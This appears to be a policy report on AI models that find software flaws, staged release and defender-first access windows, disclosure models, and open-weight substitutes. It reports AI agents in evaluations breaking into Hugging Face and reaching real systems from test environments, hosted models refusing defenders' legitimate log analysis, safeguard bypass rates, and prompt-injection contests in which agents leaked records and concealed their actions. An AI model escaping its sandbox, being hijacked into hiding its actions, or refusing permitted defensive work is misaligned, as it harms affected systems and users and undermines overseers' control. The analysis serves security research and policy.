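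Mozilla is the clearest success. Landolt and colleagues report that it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. Mozilla was unusually well placed to benefit because it maintains the code, has staff who know it well and can update most copies of Firefox automatically.

Anthropic also uses its models to search other people's open-source software for vulnerabilities, which it reports to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Progress there has been slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's counts for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. The May figure for candidates comes from Garrity.

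| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, which are possible flaws flagged by a model, and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. That rate may not hold for all 37,966, because the most serious candidates had priority. The firms also count a flaw as real if someone else has already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it hardly matters in practice.

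The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were much less impressed by a newer Anthropic service that sends them findings without human review. Of 34 published reports, they judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities. They had not yet assessed the other nine. This is one project and a different process, but it shows how much work unchecked reports can create.

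In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) named human checking as the bottleneck. By then, the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Repair is another bottleneck. In November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the patches deployed.

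### What a low count can mean

Garrity's July audit for VulnCheck compared the 23,019 claimed findings with 126 published CVEs, one of which was known to have been exploited. By 9 November the count had risen to 442 CVEs, two of them known to have been exploited (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The 442 are about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. VulnCheck concludes that the warnings about Mythos were overblown. The security expert Bruce Schneier was also sceptical in June, complaining in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to check its claims.

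The number of CVEs is a poor measure of how many flaws defenders fixed. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone are more than twice the 126 CVEs that Garrity could attribute to Anthropic in July. Several things keep the count low:

- Anthropic follows a convention of waiting up to 90 days before it discloses a flaw, so the published entries lag behind the discoveries.
- Maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing any entry.
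- A partner that finds a flaw in its own product with Mythos need not credit Anthropic.

A wider effect might show up in the number of flaws that large software makers disclose. Epoch AI found a spike in disclosures from 21 such organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of it. That would include discoveries made with other companies' models, so the spike can't be used to measure how much Glasswing contributed.

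Even the number of fixes is disputed. Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws, while VulnCheck found 217 marked as fixed in the company's public ledger, just 15 more than in September. Both figures describe the same programme on the same date, and it is unclear why they differ so much. Most ledger entries are coded fingerprints that hide the details until disclosure, so outsiders cannot resolve the difference by checking the flaws themselves.

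The low number of attacks is also hard to interpret. Defenders may have repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, in which case the programme succeeded, or attackers may have had no interest in them, in which case it achieved little. Attackers exploit about 0.6% of new CVEs within 31 days. At that rate, they would have exploited two or three of the 442 flaws, and they exploited two. Glasswing's flaws therefore seem to be exploited about as often as others, but the published CVEs leave out flaws that partners fixed quietly, which may include the most dangerous.

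A fairer test would compare similar projects that received Anthropic's reports at different times. The company has far more candidate vulnerabilities than it can check, so some projects have to wait anyway. If it chose the order at random within each level of severity, researchers could later see whether attackers broke into the projects that received reports early less often. Because attacks are rare, the test would need many projects and perhaps years.

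Rediscovery of known flaws offers some evidence sooner. If other people keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably can too, so fixing them early matters more. VulnCheck reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November. Such a sudden jump probably reflects a change in record-keeping as well as new rediscoveries. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports a rising rate of rediscovery. The company no longer believes that a flaw will stay private for months, so for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will wait 30 days instead of 90 before disclosing serious ones, and 45 days for the rest.

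### When a substitute arrives

The advantage that Glasswing gave defenders shrank once other models caught up. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported sceptics' point that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already launched, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. However, GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and OpenAI could close a criminal's account.

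GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a more serious challenge because Z.ai released its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can run it privately. Z.ai staged the release too, but gave selected security partners only two weeks to test the model before it published the weights. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison.

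Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but that models comparable to Mythos Preview have now arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has an interest in this comparison. Regardless of the comparison, Z.ai cannot withdraw or update copies that others have downloaded.

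Defenders therefore had roughly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a comparable model that anyone could run. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix 271 flaws, but too short for most open-source maintainers, who by early November had released patches for only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. More time might have helped, but only if checking and repair had kept pace with discovery. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

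Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, little more than a month after its weights were released. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence either way, because Amazon took 73 days to publish its account of the MONAI Label break-in, and developers have no records of how their models are used on private hardware.

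Critics say that restricting Mythos hurt defenders rather than attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that an earlier open-weight model had already given attackers a capable agent they could run unobserved, while defenders were denied Anthropic's best model. Baptista and Chen report a similar argument from Z.ai, which wants advanced defensive tools to reach open-source developers and small security teams as well as a few chosen partners.

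The criticism is fair for defenders outside Glasswing, who had to protect themselves without the model. But it doesn't justify releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April, since attackers would have received it on the same day as the maintainers. It better supports giving more defenders access quickly once a substitute is close. Anthropic has moved in that direction. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company combined Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one scheme with three tiers of access.

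### Access before release under Executive Order 14409

The United States government has adopted a voluntary version of defender-first access. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".

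Section 3(b) tells agencies to design a framework under which a developer may do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. A developer could therefore follow the framework in full and still give hospitals or software makers only a day's head start. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

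An early government stage could also reduce the time defenders have. If the government tests a new model for 30 days when a rival is about to release a similar one, software makers can't use the new model during that time to find flaws in their own software. The government can make up for this by using the time to repair important systems or prepare the partners.

Other parts of the order address the slow repairs that held back Glasswing. Section 2 sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and help distribute patches. It also directs agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing partners by technical skill might pass over these defenders.

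The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets. The government has not always kept to voluntary measures. According to the same report, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. The order can do little about a foreign developer such as Z.ai.

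The order covers only models with advanced hacking skills. It has no rules on how many people may use a new agent or what permissions the agent gets, so it offers little protection against prompt injection. A shopping agent with a saved payment card could be easy to hijack, yet fall well below the order's threshold because it can't write exploits.

Agents can also cause harm before any outsider has access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's *Security* lists an article from that month about three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Limiting customer access would not have prevented these incidents, because the agents were still in the developers'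 own tests, so the test environment has to be secure before the first stage of deployment begins.

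## How long a head start defenders need: two models

A developer that gives defenders early access to a new model has to decide how long to wait before releasing it to everyone else. Releasing it too soon gives attackers the model before most fixes are finished, while waiting too long leaves many people without a model they could have used to protect themselves.

Two papers from July 2026 try to work out how long defenders' head start should be. Both deal with attackers and defenders who use the same AI model to search for flaws in ordinary software, so they apply to attacks carried out with an agent. They offer little guidance on how fast to release an agent that attackers might hijack.

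### Deadlines for publishing a flaw

Both papers draw on the older question of how long to keep the details of a software flaw secret. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), a public body such as CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of flaws, gives the vendor a deadline, after which the details become public whether or not a patch exists. The vendor pays for the patch while its customers bear much of the loss from attacks, so the vendor tends to patch more slowly than is best for society.

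The best deadline falls between publishing at once, which would leave customers exposed with nothing to install, and promising permanent secrecy, which would take the pressure off the vendor. It should be short enough to make the vendor hurry, and more time does not always produce a better patch. If some customers can protect themselves without one, such as by switching off the affected function, the deadline can be shorter, though this sometimes raises total losses because other customers have no such option.

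The usual disclosure deadline is 90 days. Landolt and colleagues argue that it works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before someone else finds it, and attackers need a while to turn a released patch into an exploit. AI agents make all three conditions less likely to hold.

In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019), releasing an update also shows a hacker where the flaw is, so disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could easily find a zero-day anyway. Landolt and colleagues argue that if AI makes finding flaws almost effortless, controlling when details come out protects hardly anyone, and the remaining way to favour defenders is to give them a better AI model than attackers have.

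### A race between one attacker and one defender

Landolt and colleagues describe the release of a new AI model as a game in which the laboratory moves first by announcing a window, measured in weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, and the attacker has to use the previous generation until the window closes. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also withhold the new model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

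The attacker and the defender then race over one, two or three flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw:

- The defender finds the flaw, writes a patch, tests it and ships it.
- The attacker finds the flaw, writes an exploit and can then use it every week. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can instead work backwards from the patch to an exploit.

Shipping always succeeds. Every other step before the attack itself has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model, and a side that fails can try again the next week. For the two most recent models in the study, the chances are:

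| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Either side finds the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Attacker writes an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Attacker derives an exploit from the patch | 17% | 29% |
| Defender writes a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Defender tests the patch | 29% | 37% |

After the patch ships, about a ninth of all systems install it each week, so all of them are patched after nine weeks. The damage from an attack in a given week equals the share of systems still unpatched. For example, an attack three weeks after the patch ships does 67% of the damage it would have done before.

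A step with a weekly chance of 25% takes four weeks on average. Adding up these averages for one flaw, and leaving out the attacker's route through the patch, shows who tends to finish first:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
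| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

The attacker's lead comes only partly from the defender's longer list of steps, which is the explanation Landolt and colleagues give. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender would still finish first on average. The attacker leads with later models because, by these estimates, AI improved faster at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches.

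The researchers find each side's best play by working backwards from the last week, choosing the best move in every possible position. When both sides get each new model together, attack frequency (apparently the share of weeks in which the attacker exploits a flaw) rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's total loss barely changes, from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week's attack on a completely unpatched population. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the loss to 9.47.

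### Where the 24 weeks come from

The laboratory picks the window that maximizes the defender's benefit minus a penalty for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview, the best window is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. The second flaw lengthens the window because the defender can attempt only one step a week.

The 24-week window lowers the defender's loss by 3.48 and attack frequency to 0.27. The loss falls by 3.75 when the attacker can use only Opus 4.6, so a longer window would reduce it only slightly more.

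The result depends heavily on the cost of delay, which nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 a week, or a twentieth of the damage from a week's attack on unpatched systems. They chose this value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor as long as possible. A laboratory that loses more from each week of waiting should choose a shorter window, so they present the best window's length as a function of the cost of delay.

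The game also has at most three flaws, while Mythos Preview's users found thousands. It is kept this small because the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of flaws. Real defenders also work in parallel. Still, as in the game, the window probably has to be longer when each team has more flaws to fix. Mozilla's security staff can work on many at once, but a volunteer with ten reports waiting may need far more than 24 weeks.

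Landolt and colleagues also checked whether a window remains the best choice if their success rates are wrong. For one flaw, they drew 150 sets of rates for each of four successive model releases. A window was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, with typical lengths from 11 to 25 weeks. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a window was best in 95% of draws and prevented 23% of attacks on average.

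This check offers limited reassurance because the rates and their margins of error come from a panel of language models. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each assigned the role of a different security expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, estimated the weekly chances from the same test results. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so their estimates could agree closely and still be wrong. Part of their evidence was the Zero Day Clock, whose figures exaggerate how much faster attackers have become. The draws also keep the speed of patch adoption fixed.

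That speed is about twice as high as it should be, because the game treats Edgescan's mean of 63 days as the time by which everyone has patched. The average times above show roughly what a correction would do:

| Patch adoption | Damage if both have Mythos Preview | Damage if the attacker has Opus 4.6 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete after 63 days | 7.6 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Exponential, mean of 63 days | 12.1 | 7.6 | 37% |

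The absolute reduction is 4.5 either way, but much more damage remains when adoption is slower. These figures leave out chance and the attacker's route through the patch. The full game with one flaw gives a smaller average gain of 2.17. The table still suggests that correcting the error would preserve the case for a window but make the window look less protective.

One of the other simplifications favors the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Another favors the attacker, who cares only about doing damage and keeps attacking however much it costs.

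In the paper's model, the defender's speed at testing and writing patches had the largest effect on whether attacks succeeded, and the attacker's speed at reverse-engineering a patch had the smallest. This fits Project Glasswing, where checking and fixing flaws slowed defenders more than finding them did.

The most questionable assumption is that the attacker can't get a comparable model during the window. A rival developer may release one in week 6, or a spy may steal the original in week 2. After that, the attacker is as well equipped as the defender, and continuing to restrict access only keeps the model from everyone else.

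### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) focuses on who can find substitutes for a withheld model. State agencies and organised criminals may be able to steal the model, copy it or switch to a foreign equivalent, while small hospitals and volunteer programmers usually can't. Withholding a model could therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

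Under Commey's illustrative starting values, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. The chance of finding one stays constant throughout the search. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute even without the release. Immediate release would therefore give the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders a capability they would otherwise still lack at that point.

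That alone does not justify release, because release would also help opportunistic attackers, who use a model only if it is easy to get. They have almost no substitutes, so they would get nearly the full benefit. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than attackers do. If defenders take eight months on average and attackers take five years, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' abilities within a year as to the defenders'.

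A defender-first window gives selected defenders a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Let m be the defenders' deployment rate per year, s the attackers' substitution rate per year and T the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)T)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Both rates are easier to understand as average times. Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 per year means that defenders take 0.4 years on average, or about five months, to go from receiving the model to having protection in place.

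With m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, Landolt and colleagues' 24-week window (168 days) succeeds with probability 0.58. If attackers need only four months on average (s = 3), this falls to 0.42. Other values give:

| Length of window | m = 2.5, s = 0.95 | m = 2.5, s = 3 | m = 5, s = 0.95 | m = 5, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 90 days | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 168 days | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
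| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

When attackers find substitutes quickly, extending the window from 168 days to a year raises the chance only from 0.42 to 0.45. Doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 0.61. A developer in this position would do better to spend money helping defenders test and install fixes than to extend the window.

The formula describes one deployment. If many defenders work at the same rate, 0.58 is also the expected share that finish in time, but they would tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on when the attacker gets a substitute. Almost none would have finished if that happened in week 3, and almost all would have if it took two years.

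A deployment rate of 2.5 looks optimistic for open-source software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws it had reported to maintainers. Even if all 629 were among the 1,596 it had reported by 22 May, only 39% of that group would have had a known patch more than five months later. That implies a rate of about 1.1 at most, unless maintainers fixed many flaws without Anthropic noticing. This estimate also leaves out the time users take to install patches. At a rate of 1.1, a 168-day window succeeds with probability 0.33 if s is 0.95, and 0.23 if s is 3.

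Restrictions sometimes delay defenders directly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's response team wanted to use AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey recounts that hosted commercial models refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. This is one incident, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such requests or how long defenders wait for an exception.

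### Which policy wins, and how often

Commey also compares the overall benefits and harms of four policies. Controlled access keeps the model on the developer's servers or within an approved group. A defender-first window gives selected defenders early access, then releases the weights with safeguards. The other two policies release the weights immediately, one with safeguards and the other with few restrictions. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but casual ones often won't manage it.

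For the main comparison, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and recorded which policy performed best in each. A second comparison used a wider range for each input.

| Policy | Share of settings won, main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

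With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of settings and nearly unrestricted release wins 0.5%. These shares show how much of a range each policy wins and are not probabilities. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the arguments, without data to set them.

The individual inputs are more informative. Controlled access is the best option in 2.5% of settings when opportunistic misuse does the least harm and in 38.2% when it does the most. The attackers' substitution rate matters less. Controlled access is best in 25.3% of the quarter of settings with the slowest substitution and in 12.9% of the quarter with the fastest. Arguing for or against release only because attackers will soon have a substitute therefore leaves out inputs that matter more.

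The window came out ahead in 642 settings, but in 118 of them the margin was too small to mean much. At the baseline values, it scored −1.067, compared with −1.112 for immediate release with safeguards.

The best window at those values lasts 1.72 years, more than three times as long as Landolt and colleagues' 24 weeks. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. Much of the window's length also comes from benefits of waiting other than the head start. Keeping opportunistic attackers away for a year is worth 0.21 in Commey's units, more than the 0.17 in benefits that the public forgoes. Waiting also postpones the one-time loss from releasing weights that nobody can recall. A window can therefore be worthwhile in this calculation even if the selected defenders achieve very little during it.

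Anthropic and OpenAI usually give some customers early or special access to a model and then sell a hosted version with safeguards, without publishing the weights. None of the four policies quite matches this practice. An attacker using the hosted version has to get round the safeguards and may lose the account. Commey's window ends with the release of weights that attackers can keep for good, and Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker gets the model's full abilities once the window closes. Both therefore probably overstate the harm a hosted model would cause after the window closes.

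### How soon substitutes arrive

The best evidence on substitution speed comes from tests of open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well as new open-weight ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

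The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In attacks on simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has only a few such networks. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on a network cost roughly $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

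If attackers take four to seven months on average to get a substitute, s is between 1.7 and 3, well above Commey's 0.95. Assuming m is 2.5, a 168-day window then has a 0.42 to 0.51 probability of succeeding.

Commey cautions that the lag between release dates differs from the time an attacker needs to get a usable substitute. The lag can overstate that time, because some attackers can steal the model or bypass a rival product's safeguards. OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, so an attacker who could bypass its safeguards hardly had to wait. The lag can also understate the time. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its open-weight model Kimi K3, more than many criminals and nearly all small defenders can get.

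AISI adds that its estimate does not show how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 provided an early test. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's AI testing centre, reports these results:

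| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's code, from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 on average |

Whether Kimi K3 counts as a substitute depends on what an attacker wants to do. No model had completed The Last Ones before April, so criminals who attack small, badly defended networks got an open-weight substitute of sorts in under four months. An attacker who wanted to break into Chrome still had nothing comparable.

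GLM-5.3, whose weights came out about five months after Mythos Preview's announcement, was a closer match. Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that it crossed the same capability threshold. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. If Barry counts back from GLM-5.3's release, that level predates Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. Whether the lag is five months or seven would matter for the length of a window, but the lag probably differs from one hacking skill to another.

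Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, may shorten the lag. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale since at least late 2024. The agencies believe it significantly shortened the companies' development times, but the advisory's summary has no estimate of how many months they saved. They report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had collected billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

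The copies tend to be worse than the originals. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told him that foreign companies cannot reproduce the full capabilities of US models this way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking. One possible reason is that hosted models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer useful answers to copy.

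If distillation matters, the attackers' substitution rate depends partly on the release policy. A company can collect millions of answers from a publicly sold model, but far fewer from one that only vetted partners can use. A defender-first window would then slow the arrival of substitutes as well as give defenders time. Commey lists distillation among the routes to a substitute but keeps the rate fixed when comparing policies. The benefit shrinks if a rival sells a similar model during the window, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

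The chance of success depends on how substitutes' arrival times vary, as well as on the average. Commey's formula assumes that a substitute that has not yet appeared is as likely to appear in the first week as in the twentieth, whereas a rival usually needs some months to train one. Suppose substitutes take 150 days on average and m is 2.5. The formula gives a 168-day window a 0.45 chance of success. If the substitute always arrives on exactly day 150, the chance is 0.64, because defenders can count on those 150 days. The fixed delay is probably the closer approximation for open-weight releases, and Commey's formula for theft.

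### What would decide between the models

In both papers, giving everyone a model at once can leave defenders worse off, because attackers may need less time than defenders to turn it into something useful. In both, early access protects people only once the resulting fixes are installed, and withholding the model indefinitely is usually not the best choice.

A defender-first window is the right policy in 80% to 95% of draws for Landolt and colleagues, and in 31.3% of settings for Commey. This seems to be their largest disagreement, but the percentages measure different things. Landolt and colleagues vary only how good the AI models are at each step, and the only benefit of public release in their model is that it ends the losses from waiting. Commey also varies the benefits of wide access, the harm from casual attackers and the value of having many independent defenders. Landolt and colleagues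 assume a single defender who always gets the new model during a window, while Commey's window leaves out more than half of the defensive capacity that an open release would reach.

Faster AI progress also has different effects in the two papers. In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, a bigger jump in ability lengthens the best window, because the attacker would gain more from the new model. Faster substitution, in Commey's analysis, reduces the head start that any window can provide. Both effects were present in 2026, when Mythos Preview was a large jump in ability and substitutes followed within months.

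Landolt and colleagues' result fits the open-weight evidence reasonably well. Their 12-week window for one flaw would have closed before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. The 24-week window would have closed a few weeks after GLM-5.3 arrived, which would have wasted some time but kept most of the benefit. The result applies much less well if a state agency steals the model in the first month. Commey's analysis is the better guide to that case, and withholding the model longer would mainly keep it from less capable attackers.

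Neither paper includes the effect central to Arora, Telang and Xu's argument, that a deadline makes people work faster. Landolt and colleagues' defender always works at full speed, and Commey's deployment rate is the same however long the window lasts. If a firm deadline made defenders work faster, a shorter window could do as well as a longer one. With s at 0.95, a 90-day window in which defenders work at a rate of 4 succeeds with probability 0.57, almost the same as a 168-day window at a rate of 2.5. Vendors with paid staff might respond to a deadline, but already overloaded volunteers may not.

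Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. Four of them would do most to show which analysis fits a particular release:

- **The time each kind of attacker needs to get an adequate substitute.** If it is usually longer than the window, Landolt and colleagues' assumption does little harm. Tests of open-weight models give a rough answer for criminals, but there is almost no public evidence on theft.
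- **The time from early access to installed protection.** A developer could ask each partner to record when it received the model, when it shipped each fix and when most users had it. If attackers need four months on average, partners would have to take about three and a half months for a 168-day window to have an even chance.
- **The harm from attackers who act only when a model is easy to get.** If it is large, Commey's analysis favours controlled access or a long window, even when sophisticated attackers already have a substitute.
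- **The extra protection that comes from giving many defenders access.** If a few large vendors can fix most of the important flaws, a narrow window costs little. If thousands of small projects have to fix their own software, leaving them out could cost more than the head start gains.

The other two are the time defenders need to obtain substitutes of their own and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. The records from early partners would be the easiest to collect, since the developer already knows who the partners are and when they got access. The developer could also use these records to tie the end of the window to the partners' progress, as Commey recommends. For example, it could wait until partners have tested patches for the most widely used software and then release the model without further delay.

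## The case that early exposure strengthens defences

Some developers and security researchers doubt the assumption behind staged releases and defender-first windows, that defenders gain from keeping attackers away for a while. They think systems become secure because people attack them, so an agent that spends a year with a thousand friendly users may be as easy to hijack at the end as it was at the start. The attacks would then come when the agent has millions of users and can do more damage.

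### Iterative deployment and full disclosure

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next AI system safe is to learn from how people use and misuse the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and says it also gives society time to adapt. The company used to expect AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, in which case developers could only prepare by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. In an earlier post about the models it had offered to developers since June 2020, OpenAI said it could not have learned what it had about misuse without deploying models in the real world.

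Security researchers have an older argument for full disclosure, which means publicly releasing the details of a flaw. Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) argues that flaws mostly harm customers, so vendors have little reason to fix them. He writes that companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately or threatened to sue them, and dismissed flaws announced without details as theoretical. Companies started fixing flaws only after researchers published everything. Schneier concedes that publication also informs attackers, but argues that they can find flaws by themselves and that the benefits usually far outweigh the harm. He accepts giving the vendor a head start, as long as the threat of publication remains.

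Schneier is writing about products that people already use, while OpenAI is deciding when to release new ones. Applied to agents, the combined argument has four premises:

1. Real attackers and users find flaws that laboratories miss.
2. Developers fix the flaws that people find.
3. The fixes last, and the lessons carry over to later systems.
4. Early harm is small, because early systems are weak and few people use them.

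The encryption library OpenSSL is an encouraging example. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, OpenSSL's developers simplified the code. By the end of 2016, they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities and were making three times as many changes a month as before. But OpenSSL had been in public use since the 1990s, so exposure alone had not made it secure, and it took the Heartbleed disaster to prompt this work.

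### What outsiders find

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute and several leading developers. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules in simulated settings, for example by getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. They didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts. The prizes rewarded both speed and the number of successes.

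*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor with stricter rules. Participants could attack only by planting text in something the agent would read, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what it had done.

| | 2025 contest | Successor |
|---|---|---|
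| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the 2025 contest, participants got every model to misbehave in every type of scenario they tried. In the successor contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who can try hundreds of times is likely to succeed.

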